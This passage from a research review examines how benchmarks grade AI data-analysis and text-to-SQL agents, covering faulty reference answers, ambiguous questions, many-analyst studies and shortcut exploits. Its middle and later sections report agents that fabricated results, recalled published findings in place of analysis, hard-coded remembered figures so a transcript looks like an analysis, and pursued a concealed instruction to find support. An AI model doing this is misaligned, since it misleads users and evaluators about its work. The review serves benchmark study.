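The human score is also hard to reconcile with a grader that is wrong half the time. BIRD's website, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, lists a score of 92.96% for data engineers and database students. They could hardly have matched so many reference answers if a careful person would reject half of those answers. Either many of the faults don't affect the result, or the people tested shared the annotators' conventions, or the hidden test set has far fewer faults than the public questions.

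### Repairs since the audit

Both benchmarks have changed since the versions that Jin and colleagues examined. BIRD's team had already fixed every error they found in the development set in September 2023, and they announced a revision of Mini-Dev in July 2025 (BIRD, 2025). In November 2025, two months before the audit paper, they announced that a group led by five PhD researchers had reviewed every development question again. BIRD's team thanked Arcwise for its suggestions in the announcement but didn't mention Jin and colleagues.

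The sample entry in that announcement suggests that some problems may remain. The task is to give a school's characteristics, "including" four named ones, such as the grades taught. The reference query returns ten columns, among them the number of free meals and the total enrolment. BIRD's comparison rejects results with missing columns, so an agent that returned the school's name and the four named characteristics would fail. One entry can't show how common this is in the revised set, but a new audit of a random sample could.

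The Spider 2.0 team's first fix, in July 2025, was to reword 71 of the 121 questions to remove ambiguity. This lowered the error rate only from 66.1% to 62.8%. (*Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, a shorter paper by Jin, Choi and colleagues, gives the 66.1% figure.) The rewording also introduced new errors in six examples. One question asked for the percentage of motorcyclists killed in collisions but now defined it as deaths divided by collisions, which can exceed 100% because one collision can kill more than one rider.

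XLANG Lab revised the reference queries on 29 October 2025, after the audit, so the audit's 62.8% figure describes an older version. The figure also covers only the public references, which may not be typical of the other 426. The lab's official site, *Spider 2.0*, now lists a top score of 90.31%. That could mean most references are now right. It could also mean developers have tuned their systems to reproduce the wrong ones, because the lab released stored answers for self-evaluation in 2024.

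A correct reference answer can go out of date. Some Spider questions use live data that has changed since the annotators ran their queries, so an agent can fail by giving the current answer. Emergence AI's *Spider2 Under the Microscope* therefore recommends testing on a fixed copy of the data.

### Whether ambiguous questions should stay

Almost everyone agrees that a query with swapped coordinates needs fixing, but they disagree about how to handle ambiguous questions. Jin and colleagues count ambiguity as an error and rewrite the question. Their version of the Grand Prix question covers every year of the race and asks for the driver's ID. Emergence AI would either remove the ambiguity or accept several valid queries.

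BIRD's team also reworded unclear questions, but they describe ambiguity as "an inherent feature of natural language" and don't expect to remove it all. Zanoli and colleagues kept the ambiguous columns in ELT-Bench for a similar reason. People often leave things out when they ask for an analysis, so a benchmark whose questions all specify the year, the unit and the output columns would overstate how well an agent handles ordinary requests.

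This is a good argument for testing agents on ambiguous questions, but a poor one for keeping such questions in a benchmark that allows one reply and stores one answer. The score then measures how well an agent predicts the annotator's habits because, as with the football column in ELT-Bench, a lucky guess passes and an agent that asks what the user means gets no marks.

BIRD's team plan to add a setting in which agents can ask for clarification, modeled on *BIRD-INTERACT*. That benchmark has 600 tasks with ambiguous parts, and an agent can question a simulated user. The two sides are compatible if benchmarks test analysis separately from how agents deal with ambiguity. Tests of analysis would use clear questions with a single reference answer, and tests of ambiguity would use unclear questions and give the agent someone to ask.

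### What agents do when the goal is missing

Text-to-SQL questions usually leave out a detail, whereas *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) removes the goal itself from tasks in which agents build predictive models. Each of its two sets pairs every clear task with an ambiguous version and keeps the original scoring.

Researchers changed 51 tasks from DSBench so that the agent can't tell what to predict. In one task, the agent originally had to predict the number of bicycles rented each hour, given in a column called `count`. The researchers changed the request to a "value", renamed `count` as `val_1`, and added an invented column, `val_2`. They filled `val_2` with the same values in a different order and adjusted it so that the other data predicted both columns about equally well. They also replaced the names of the other columns with codes.

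Another 61 tasks, from MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning competitions, specify what to predict but not how the result will be scored. For example, one task is to detect cacti in aerial photographs, but it doesn't specify whether to submit probabilities or yes-or-no answers.

Five models attempted each task in its clear form, in its ambiguous form, and in its ambiguous form with the chance to ask one question. Another model answered the question truthfully. These are the results when the target was unclear, on a scale from 0 to 1:

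| Model | Predicted the wrong target | Score, clear | Score, ambiguous | Score, could ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 47% | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 |

The error rates of 39% to 63% are about what even a human expert would get by choosing between two equally plausible columns without asking which one was meant, so they don't show that the agents analysed the data badly. An agent could, however, have pointed out that it was guessing. Gemini 3 Flash explicitly noted the ambiguity in its working in 64% of runs, but its final answers never invited the user to correct the choice, and no model's did in more than 4% of runs. In the bicycle task, Gemini 3 Flash treated the two columns as casual and registered riders,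 added them together and predicted the sum.

For four of the five models, at least half of the final answers stated which target the agent had chosen, so Stoisser and colleagues overstate slightly when they call these failures silent. A user who read those answers carefully could have caught the mistake, but the grader checked only the predictions.

Leaving out the scoring method lowered scores less, by 0.04 to 0.09. The agents optimised for the wrong measure in 5% to 18% of runs. In another 8% to 49%, they submitted something that was barely an attempt, such as the same prediction for every row. Ambiguity probably wasn't the main cause of these submissions, because GPT-5.4 Nano still produced them in 46% of runs when it could ask questions, compared with 49% when it couldn't.

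Being able to ask is useful only if the agent knows when to do it. When the instructions simply allowed a question, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked one on every task, clear or not. The researchers also tried a stricter instruction, which said to ask only if the task couldn't be solved from the prompt and data, and warned of a penalty for unnecessary questions. The table shows how often each model then asked:

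| Model | Target unclear | Same tasks, clear | Scoring unclear | Same tasks, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96% | 2% | 16% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 51% | 8% | 0% | 5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

Stoisser and colleagues conclude that agents can't reliably tell when to ask. That holds for the scoring tasks, but both larger Gemini figures in the first column show that some models can tell when the target is missing. Even on the scoring tasks, not asking may have been a fair response to the instruction. An agent can build a reasonable cactus detector without knowing the exact measure, so the task was arguably solvable as written.

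The ambiguity in these tasks is also more extreme than most people would meet at work, where columns usually have meaningful names and a colleague can explain what the model is for. The figures therefore don't measure how often agents misread ordinary requests. But the paired design solves a problem caused by the ambiguous questions left in BIRD and ELT-Bench, because it tests whether an agent can do the analysis, using the clear version, separately from whether it notices that something is missing, using the ambiguous one. If the benchmark also counts needless questions on the clear version, an agent no longer gains an advantage by asking about everything.

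## Questions with more than one defensible analysis

One QRData task that LAMBDA attempted concerns drone blades from two suppliers. The file records whether each blade passed inspection. The task gives the hypothesis that the higher-quality blades pass 3% more often than the standard ones, and asks for the p-value. LAMBDA answered 0.006. The reference answer is 0.012, so every grader that Zheng and Hsu tried rejected LAMBDA's answer.

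The two numbers come from the same calculation. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from the hypothesis as the observed one, if the hypothesis is true. Let d be the observed difference in pass rates and SE its standard error. LAMBDA computed

z = (d − 0.03) / SE

and then the probability of a value above z. This is a one-sided test. A two-sided test also counts results equally far below the hypothesis, which doubles the probability from 0.006 to 0.012.

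Zheng and Hsu call LAMBDA's answer a "genuine analytical error" and also "statistically defensible". Which label fits depends on what the person asking wants to know. On the more literal reading, the hypothesis is that the gap is 3 points, so a gap of 1 counts against it as much as a gap of 5, and the test should be two-sided. But a buyer might want to know whether the better blades win by more than 3 points, because a smaller margin wouldn't justify their price. Then only a larger gap matters, and the one-sided result of 0.006 is right. LAMBDA's analysis is sound for this slightly different question, and it described its result as evidence that the better blades pass "at least 3% more frequently". It had seen only the first rows of the file when it wrote the test, so it didn't pick the direction to get a smaller number.

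A clearer version of the task would be to test whether the difference in pass rates is anything other than 3 percentage points, in either direction. This wording would also remove a second ambiguity, since "3% more" than a pass rate of 90% could mean 93% or 92.7%.

### Choices that a clear question leaves open

Better wording would fix the blade task, but an analyst may still have a lot to decide when the question is clear and the data are sound. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams the same file and asked whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The file covered 2,053 players and 146,028 pairings of a player with a referee. The teams faced decisions such as these:

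| Decision | In the red-card data |
|---|---|
| Missing values | About 470 players had no skin-tone rating, and 367 had no listed position |
| Outliers | Five unusual cases strongly affected one team's result |
| Covariates (other factors to adjust for) | The 29 teams used 21 different combinations |
| Statistical model | 15 teams used logistic models, 6 Poisson, 6 linear and 2 something else |
| Repeated appearances of the same people | 5 teams made no allowance for them, and the rest used several methods |

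The teams' results, converted to odds ratios, ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and 1.31 means the odds of a red card were 31% higher for the darkest-skinned players than for the lightest-skinned. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in this direction. The other nine found no significant effect in either direction.

Counting significant results makes the disagreement look larger than it was, because many of the teams' confidence intervals overlap. Two teams reported the same odds ratio, 1.28, but one had an interval of 1.04 to 1.57 and the other 0.77 to 2.13. Only the first interval excludes 1, so only that team's result was significant. A grader that compared odds ratios would give both teams the same grade, but one that compared conclusions about significance would fail one of them.

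Neither the analysts' expertise nor their colleagues' ratings of each analysis readily explained the spread. But the teams argued over whether some choices were defensible. Several had adjusted for a player's league or club, but the file gave only the ones he was in when the data were collected, while the red cards came from his whole career. The organisers asked ten teams to rerun their models without these covariates and let them decide which version to submit.

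The same pattern appears in other fields. Breznau and colleagues (2022) had 73 teams test a hypothesis about immigration and social policy on the same data. The teams disagreed even about the direction of the effect, as Gao and Xiao (2026) note in *When AI Analysts Disagree*.

### Automated analysts with a fixed target

Teams can also differ because they estimate different quantities. A difference in risk and a ratio of odds are different numbers even if both are correct. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, removed this source of disagreement by telling every analyst exactly which quantity to estimate. Their analysts were agents, so they could repeat each task many times. They used three datasets:

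| Data | Hypothesis to test | Quantity to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Red cards | Referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players | Adjusted difference in the probability of a red card |
| A randomised trial of AI coding tools | AI assistance makes programming tasks take longer | Ratio of average times with and without AI |
| US election surveys | People who watch more TV news hold policy views closer to their stated ideology | A standardised regression coefficient |

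The agents ran on four models, two from Anthropic and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. Each agent had up to an hour to clean the data, choose covariates and a model, and write a report that judged the hypothesis supported or not supported. The researchers also varied the instructions to create five personas. One was neutral, one was told that the hypothesis was probably false, and one was told that it was true. A fourth was told to search for the specification that most favoured the hypothesis while staying within accepted practice. The fifth was given the same instruction in much stronger terms and ordered not to mention it in the report.

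One of the four models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also served as the auditor and read every transcript. It checked whether the agent had estimated the right quantity, used suitable methods and actually produced the numbers in its report. In pilot runs, some agents had invented all their results, and others had recalled the published red-card findings instead of analysing the file. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed the audit. The share that failed varied greatly:

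| Model | Told it's false | Neutral | Told it's true | Told to find support | Pushed hard to find support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8% | 5% | 3% | 41% | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21% | 29% | 21% | 39% | 32% |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% | 19% | 17% | 33% | 57% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 31% | 29% | 31% | 82% | 84% |
| All | 21% | 23% | 22% | 53% | 57% |

The runs that passed still produced different results, although the data, hypothesis and quantity to be estimated were fixed. In the survey task, their estimates ranged from negative to positive. Bertran and colleagues traced the differences to the number of covariates, the type of regression, the method for calculating standard errors and how agents combined election years.

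The agent's instructions also affected its conclusions. The share of runs in which it judged the hypothesis supported was 34 percentage points higher in the survey task, and 66 points higher in the coding task, with the persona pushed hardest to find support than with the sceptical one. Just telling the agent that the hypothesis was true or false had a much smaller effect. The audit reduced these differences but didn't remove them.

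Bertran and colleagues also had to choose between one-sided and two-sided p-values, as in the blade task. The agents reported two-sided values, and the researchers halved them when the estimate lay in the predicted direction, which they describe as standard for a directional hypothesis. Halving the blade task's reference answer of 0.012 would give LAMBDA's answer of 0.006.

### When one choice explains most of the spread

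A benchmark's designer has reason to care whether the disagreement comes from dozens of small decisions or from one or two large ones. Gao and Xiao examined this using 150 agents running in Anthropic's Claude Code, 100 on Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Opus 4.6. Each agent tested six hypotheses about how trading in a large US stock-market fund changed from 2015 to 2024, using a dataset of about 7 billion rows. The design followed an earlier study in which 164 human teams tested hypotheses about market quality.

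The table gives results for four of the six. The spread is the interquartile range (the width of the band that contains the middle half of the answers), in percentage points a year.

| Trend in | Spread, all agents | Spread among agents making the same main choice | Main choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | 10.69 | 0.11 to 0.25 | Count dollars or shares |
| Quoted spread (gap between buying and selling prices) | 0.43 | 0.003 to 0.11 | Use logarithms or raw values |
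| Price impact (how far trades move the price) | 10.34 | 1.35 to 2.59, leaving out six agents with a rare measure | Which measure to use |
| Market efficiency | 2.43 | 1.45 to 2.73 | Which measure to use |

For trading volume, the result depended almost entirely on whether the agent counted dollars or shares. Agents that counted dollars found a rise of 6.1% a year, and those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Both can be true, because the price of a share rose. On market efficiency, agents disagreed even when they chose the same measure. One common measure is autocorrelation, which captures how well one price movement predicts the next. Taking its absolute value instead of keeping its sign changed the typical trend from −0.6% to +1.6% a year.

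A benchmark designer could not have found the best answer here by having the agents review each other's work or by taking the most common result. Written reviews from other agents left the spread almost unchanged. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports sharply reduced the spread among those that settled on the same measure, but mostly because they copied the reports. For trading volume, 87% of the agents that had measured it in dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had measured it in shares switched to dollars.

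The most common result also depends on the model. Only 60 of the 150 Claude agents counted shares, compared with 34 of 35 agents that Gao and Xiao ran on OpenAI's Codex. A majority vote would therefore have shown a rise in volume with one company's agents and a fall with the other's. Agents do not cover all the choices that people make, either. All 150 fitted a straight-line trend, and none used the relative-change method that 58% of the human teams preferred, though the wording of the instructions may have encouraged this.

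### Measuring how unusual an answer is

Instead of asking how far an answer is from one reference, a grader could ask how it compares with all the answers that reasonable analyses would give. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, propose a number for this, the m-value, short for multiverse value. (Statisticians call the full set of reasonable analyses of a question its multiverse.) For a reported result t, it is

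m(t) = 2 × min{Pr(T ≤ t), Pr(T ≥ t)}

where T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from those that contain no major errors. A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and imagines new data, whereas an m-value keeps the data fixed and imagines other analyses. A result in the middle of the distribution has an m-value near 1, and one far out in either tail has an m-value near 0.

To estimate the distribution, Miao and colleagues gave agents survey data on immigration and support for the welfare state. They assigned some agents a pro-immigration belief, some an anti-immigration belief and some no stated belief. The agents logged every specification they tried. Of more than 6,000 specifications, 4,392 passed quality control and review by another model. About 71% of these gave a negative effect and the rest a positive one. The measure of immigration mattered most. Counts of immigrants already in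 a country tended to give negative effects, and counts of new arrivals positive ones.

They then compared 897 specifications reported by human researchers with this distribution. If the human results were typical draws from it, about 5% would have m-values below 0.05, but 13.5% did. One analysis reported a very strong negative effect (z-score −12.2, m-value 0.03). The m-value formula implies that only about 1.5% of the agents' specifications, or about 66, gave a result at least as negative. Miao and colleagues see the excess of extreme results as a sign of selective reporting.

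People may also analyse data differently from agents. About a fifth of the human specifications used methods that no agent specification used, and Gao and Xiao's agents missed a method that most human teams used. An unusual method can give an unusual result without anyone having searched for that result.

This is also the main objection to grading with m-values, which measure how unusual an answer is, not whether it is wrong. If most agents overlook duplicate rows in a table, an agent that removes them gets an unusual answer and a low m-value. A low m-value is therefore better used to flag an analysis for a person to read than to fail it automatically. The reference distribution for the immigration question cost about $100, which is cheap enough for this use.

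Studies also disagree about how much an agent's assigned beliefs affect its results. In Miao and colleagues' main experiment, the gap in estimates between agents assigned opposing beliefs was 72% as large as the gap the team found between human researchers with opposing views. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), which used a similar immigration question, reports that an anti-immigration prompt changed the agents' methods but not their overall estimates or verdicts. Miao and colleagues' agents each tried 100 specifications before picking one to report, which may have given their beliefs more opportunity to influence the result.

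### Specifying the method

The simplest way to grade an open question is to reword it so that only one analysis fits. Adding the words "number of shares" to the trading-volume question is enough to bring agents' answers within a fraction of a percentage point of each other. The blade question needs to specify a null value and a direction.

Other questions need much longer instructions. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the red-card study and let them depart from it if they saw a reason to. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original figure, and the details the team had left unstated didn't change the conclusion. This was one specification of one question, but it suggests that a detailed method section can make a single reference answer fair. The researchers' main experiment shows that naming the quantity alone may not be enough.

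A benchmark that specifies the method cannot test whether the agent would have chosen a suitable one. In the red-card example, an agent told which covariates to use never has to notice that the league column is out of date. This may be acceptable if the benchmark is presented only as a measure of how accurately agents follow instructions. A designer who also wants to measure judgement could set each question twice, once with the method and once without, and grade the open version differently.

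### Accepting more than one answer

Another option is to store several answers. For the trading-volume question, the grader could accept values close to +6.1% or −4.6%. It should not accept everything in between, because that range includes zero, and neither way of counting gives a flat trend. In the red-card study, a grader that accepted any odds ratio between the lowest and highest, 0.89 and 2.93, would pass both an agent that found no effect and one that found the odds nearly tripled. A range works when answers differ because of rounding or random variation, but different analytical choices usually produce separate groups of answers.

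Each stored answer should also come with the choice that produces it, and the grader should check that the agent's method matches. Otherwise, every extra answer on the list gives incorrect work another chance to pass. For example, 0.006 is the result of a one-sided test on the blades, so an agent that reports 0.006 but says it ran a two-sided test has made a mistake, even though 0.006 is on the list. To catch this, the grader has to read the method from the code or require the agent to state it in a fixed form.

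Someone has to decide which analyses are defensible enough for their answers to go on the list, preferably before seeing those answers. Gao and Xiao built a procedure for this while checking the robustness of ten published papers. One agent lists the possible choices at each step of an analysis. A second rates each option by whether it is theoretically justified, statistically valid and different from the others. A third agent runs the code only after the options have been rated. Across the ten papers, the second agent rated 952 options valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. Each paper cost between $28 and $96 to process.

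Many options were questionable, so deciding which ones belong on the list takes judgement. For three of the ten papers, the rejected options included the main choice in the published analysis. That choice may have been wrong, but a human expert would need to review such cases before a benchmark failed an agent for making the same one.

### Scoring the decisions

A grader can also mark the steps of an analysis instead of its result. Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *BLADE*, made an early attempt. Their benchmark has 12 research questions with data, including the one about red cards. To build the answer key, they recruited 11 experienced analysts, who worked independently and then judged each other's decisions. They also judged decisions generated by GPT-4, to widen the range of options. The final key contains 536 accepted decisions of three kinds:

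| Kind of decision | Accepted | How the grader matches it |
|---|---|---|
| Which concepts to include, and in what role | 118 | A language model judges whether two descriptions mean the same |
| How to transform the data | 246 | The resulting columns are equal, or the steps have the same structure |
| Which statistical model and variables to use | 172 | A language model compares descriptions of the models |

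To score transformations, the grader turns the agent's code into a diagram of how each column was made. If a column's values equal those in an expert's analysis, the agent gets credit for all the steps that led to that column, regardless of their order. A second, looser comparison ignores exact settings, so an agent that keeps players above a threshold of 0.45 can match an expert who used 0.5.

Gu and colleagues score agents on precision, which is how well an agent's decisions match the key, and coverage, which is how much of the key the agent matches over ten runs. For statistical models, every system they tested scored below 35% on precision and below 13% on coverage. The systems date from 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to current agents.

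The scores are also hard to interpret. Coverage rewards variety, so an agent that repeats the same excellent analysis ten times scores badly on it. This makes sense for an agent meant to explore alternatives, but not for one that must give the shop's owner a single answer. And because the grader scores each kind of decision separately, an agent could combine a transformation from one expert's analysis with a model from another's and get credit for both, even if they don't belong together.

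A low precision score could mean that the agent chose badly or that it made a sound choice missing from the key. Even the experts agreed with each other on only 75% of transformations and 80% of concepts. They agreed on far fewer of the decisions generated by GPT-4 (27% and 13%), many of which Gu and colleagues left out of the key. This keeps out poor choices but may also exclude some that a minority of experts would defend.

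Later researchers have reused BLADE's questions more often than its scoring. *CauProphet* (2026) still scores agents by how well their models, variables and transformations match the key. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) uses the datasets but scores the analyses with a three-part rubric. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) uses the experts' decisions to study what happens when people see the alternative paths an analysis could have taken. It also warns that there is no "correct" multiverse, a warning that also applies to BLADE's key.

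*One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) takes a related approach to financial models, grading agents against the observed practice of professionals instead of one analyst's workbook. It separates the mechanical parts of the work from those that require judgement. All 24 agents tested did better on the mechanical parts, by a median of 26 percentage points. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, passed 93% of the mechanical items and 78% of the judgement items.

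The study also tested its scoring on people, which BLADE did not do. All 12 senior analysts scored at least 83.8, while students averaged 43.2 and the best agent scored 53.4. Experienced analysts should have lost marks if the grader rejected many defensible choices, so their high scores are evidence that it accepts most of them, at least those common in the profession.

### Telling a defensible answer from a mistake

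An agent can also disagree with the reference because its analysis is invalid. A third of Bertran and colleagues' runs failed the audit, so invalid work caused many of the differences between runs. The failure rate was still about 22% when nobody asked the agent to search for support. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was between 3% and 8%, but the auditor was the same model and may have been lenient towards its own way of working.

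Passing an audit doesn't prove that an analysis is defensible either. The persona pushed hardest to find support was told to maximise the evidence by any means and to keep quiet about it, yet 43% of its runs passed. Each of those analyses may look reasonable by itself. The fault is in how the agent selected it, which a grader can see only if it has the discarded attempts as well as the final report.

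Human reviewers find these judgements difficult too. Miao and colleagues used a model to check the 160 reports in their main experiment for major errors, and it passed 86% of them. They asked three people with doctoral-level training in statistics to do the same for a sample of 40. A majority of the three passed 78% of the sample, and the model agreed with that majority on 70% of the reports. But two reviewers who passed 86% and 78% of reports at random would also agree about 70% of the time. The pass rates suggest that most of the reports were acceptable, but the agreement gives little reason to trust the model's verdict on any particular one.

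Counting mismatches therefore can't show what share of analyses a benchmark with one stored answer per question wrongly rejects. LAMBDA's 81 mismatches on QRData include the blade answer, but Zheng and Hsu don't report how many of the others a statistician would defend. Finding out would require at least two statisticians to read those transcripts without seeing the reference answers and record where they disagree.

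## Wrong work that passes, and how both errors distort scores

A match with the reference answer can be as hard to interpret as a mismatch. Zheng and Hsu's reviewer counted 72 of LAMBDA's answers as matches by comparing numbers, without judging the methods behind them. An agent can produce a matching number with faulty code that happens to work on the given data, or without doing the analysis at all.

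### Coincidental matches on one database

Suppose the shop's order file covers a single year. Code that selects the March orders without checking the year returns 4.33, the same as code that does check it, so comparing results on this file can't reveal the bug. Once the file includes a second March, the faulty code would average the two months together.

Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, give a similar example. A reference query asks for people aged 34 or over, but the test database contains nobody younger. A query with no age condition returns the same names and passes. Their remedy is to run both queries on many databases, chosen like this:

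1. Make small changes to the reference query, one at a time, such as replacing 34 with 33, changing "at least" to "more than", or dropping a condition. This gives an average of 94 altered queries per question.
2. Generate 1,000 random databases with the same structure, and include values close to those in the query, such as 34 and 35.
3. Go through the databases and keep each one that exposes an altered query that the databases kept so far have missed.
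4. Accept a system's query only if it gives the same result as the reference on every database kept.

This left an average of 42 databases per question. Running the reference queries on all of them took 75 minutes on one processor, compared with 1.2 minutes on the original databases.

Zhong and colleagues applied the method to 21 systems on Spider, the predecessor of Spider 2.0. Checking results on the original database alone raised scores by an average of 6.5 percentage points, and by 11.0 points on the hardest questions. Zhong and colleagues call these figures false-positive rates, but the figures are shares of all questions, not just the wrong queries. For a system that answers 60% of questions correctly, 6.5 points would mean that about 16% of its wrong queries passed.

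Random databases can also be unrealistic. If one column records which basketball team won and two others record the scores, a random database may list the losing team as the winner. A query that finds the winner by comparing the scores would then fail the test, although it would be right for any real game. Random data can also miss rare cases. A database of dogs can distinguish a query for "younger than average" from one for "no older than average" only if it includes a dog whose age is exactly the average.

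### Searching for a database that separates two queries

A newer method, *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025), searches for such rare cases directly. It treats the contents of the database as unknowns, writes logical formulas for what each query would return, adds the condition that the two results differ, and passes everything to a solver. If one query selects IDs above 1 and the other selects IDs above 2, the solver finds a table with a single row whose ID is 2. If it finds no solution, the queries agree on every database up to the chosen size, here five rows per table. When a database existed on which the results differed, the search usually found one within seconds.

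The researchers used this to recheck the queries of ten systems that had passed BIRD's ordinary test. Scores fell by 10 to 14 points, and the top system dropped from 71.3% to 57.8%, which moved it from first place to fourth.

The 207 affected queries are more than a tenth of that system's answers, but only some of them were wrong answers that passed by luck. When Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 50 of them by hand, 26% were wrong. In another 10% the question was ambiguous, and in most of the rest the reference query was at fault. If the 26% rate holds for all 207, lucky wrong answers raised the system's score by about 3.5 points, though with a sample of 50 the true figure could be anywhere from about 2 to 5.

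One question asks for the birth date of the youngest patient with an abnormal result on a blood test. The annotator tried to exclude two codes for normal results, but the condition in the reference query excludes only one. On BIRD's database, the faulty reference and a correct query both return 28 August 1989, so the correct query passes. On the database that the solver found, the two queries return different results, so the correct query fails.

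If two queries return different results on the same database, they are not equivalent, but the difference doesn't show which one is wrong. If the reference is wrong, a stricter comparison produces false negatives by rejecting correct queries that had passed only because the test data didn't expose the reference's error. The references therefore need checking before the comparison gets stricter.

### Questions that agents answer without the data

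An agent can also match the reference without using the data. Nie and colleagues tested this on three benchmarks by withholding the data files. Accuracy fell by an average of 86.8% on DAEval, a set of short analysis questions, but by only 44.4% on DiscoveryBench and 40.5% on QRData. If these are relative falls, as the wording suggests, the models kept more than half of their accuracy on the last two benchmarks.

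Some questions need only general knowledge. One asks whether a variable called "smoke" is numerical or categorical, which a model can guess from the name. Another asks which group of migraine patients had more people free of pain after acupuncture. The agent found no data file, recognised the study as a textbook example, and typed the numbers it remembered into its code: 10 of 43 patients in the treatment group and 2 of 46 in the control group. The code printed 23.26% and 4.35%, and the agent gave the right answer. The transcript looks like an analysis, even though the agent had no data file to read.

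Nie and colleagues removed such questions from DSGym by giving each question to five leading models without the files and dropping it if at least three answered correctly. On QRData, this filtering lowered the accuracy of every model they tested, by up to about 21% in relative terms, with the largest drops among small open-weight models.

The filter is less effective against guessing. If five models guess independently at a question with three options, at least three of them will be right about 21% of the time. The filter therefore keeps the question about 79% of the time, and an agent that guesses has a one in three chance of passing it. In one of the biology questions written for DSGym, the agent must choose among 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, so a blind guess has a one in four chance of passing.

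Before applying the filter, the researchers reviewed every question by hand. They removed a QRData question whose options A and B were identical, and a DAEval question that required a p-value although its reference answer contained none. Where the rounding instructions didn't match the stored answer, they corrected the instructions.

Some doubtful questions remain. One DAEval task asks the agent to delete passengers with no recorded cabin and to fill in missing ages with "the median age of all passengers". One agent used 28, the median for everyone in the file, but the reference answer is 36, the median after the deletion. Nie and colleagues classify this as a failure to follow instructions, but the agent's reading is at least as close to the wording. Another task asks the agent to compare blood and lung cells using a file that contains no blood cells. The reference uses spleen cells instead,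 which the researchers describe as a common substitute, and an agent that used lymph node cells failed. Replying that the file had no blood cells would also have failed, though that may be the most useful answer.

### The CORE-Bench audit

Nadgir and colleagues looked for both kinds of grading error in the 45 hardest CORE-Bench tasks. A language model first searched the agents' transcripts for possible problems, and human reviewers then reviewed every failed task and everything the model had flagged. They checked whether the agent had really reproduced the result in passed tasks, and whether it could have found the answer in an existing file in all tasks.

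The audit found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks and possible shortcuts in 20. Four tasks had both, so 31 had at least one of the two.

| Problem | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference answer | 1 | The question asks for the highest value on an axis, but the reference is the lowest |
| Unclear or faulty question | 3 | The question doesn't specify which test data to use |
| Grading error | 7 | The grader accepts only the rounded form of a number that appears in two forms |
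| Unsolvable task | 4 | The data are no longer online |
| Shortcut | 20 | The agent can get the answer by counting rows in a file supplied with the code |

One shortcut involved a question about the label of the blue line in a plot. Python's standard plotting library assigns colours in a fixed order, so an agent could work out which line would be blue without running the analysis.

The 20 tasks are those where a shortcut was possible, so the count doesn't show how many passes depended on one. The researchers also didn't object if an agent ran only the code needed for the answer, though this can cause a false negative. In one task, the script sets its random seed at the start, so an agent that ran only the relevant calculation got a different p-value from the reference.

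The team removed 16 tasks, repaired 15 and added 10, which made a corrected benchmark of 39 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 with the CORE-Agent scaffold solved all 39, and five set-ups with OpenAI's models each solved 38. Since the best agents still score close to 100% with the known shortcuts gone, their earlier success probably didn't depend much on shortcuts. But the repairs also made other tasks easier to pass, so the new scores don't measure the effect of the shortcuts alone. For example, the original code produces three different p-values for one question, and the corrected grader accepts any of them.

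The way the researchers chose tasks to review may also have raised scores. For a companion set from other fields, they ran 12 agents, reread the tasks those agents failed, removed five tasks and regraded one. They then reported the same agents' scores on the remaining 19 tasks. Each removal may have been justified, but this review would not have covered a faulty task that every agent passed.

### From the observed score to the true one

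The combined effect of the two errors on a score is easy to calculate. Let p be the share of tasks the agent truly gets right, r the grader's recall, and f the share of incorrect outputs that the grader accepts. Correct work contributes pr to the score, and incorrect work contributes (1 − p)f, so the observed score is

s = pr + (1 − p)f.

Solving for p gives

p = (s − f) / (r − f).

In the invented table of 100 tasks at the start, the agent got 60 right, and the grader accepted 48 of those and 2 of the other 40. So p is 0.6, r is 0.8 and f is 0.05. The score is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 50%. Solving for p from that score gives (0.50 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 60%.

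In Zheng and Hsu's tests, 72 of the 153 answers agreed with the reference, or 47%, and no grader accepted a wrong answer. With f at zero, the score is just the recall multiplied by 47%:

| Grader | Recall | Observed score |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, last number | 26% | 12% |
| Strict, keyword-anchored | 86% | 41% |
| Strict, then language model | 97% | 46% |

Both scores are for the same answers from the same agent. Someone who saw only the 12% might decide that LAMBDA was useless for this work, while someone who saw the 46% might try it.

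Correcting a score with the formula doesn't replace a good grader, because dividing by r − f also magnifies any uncertainty in the score. With 153 tasks, a score of 12% has a margin of error of about 5 points, which grows to about 20 points after dividing by 0.26. For the grader with 97% recall, the margin hardly changes.

Estimating r and f also requires outputs that a person has checked, ideally from the same agent on the same kind of task. Even for LAMBDA, one value of r may not fit every question. Questions about categories usually needed a follow-up before the grader could find the answer, but with follow-ups they had the highest pass rate under the strict grader, at 80%.

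### How equally good agents get different ranks

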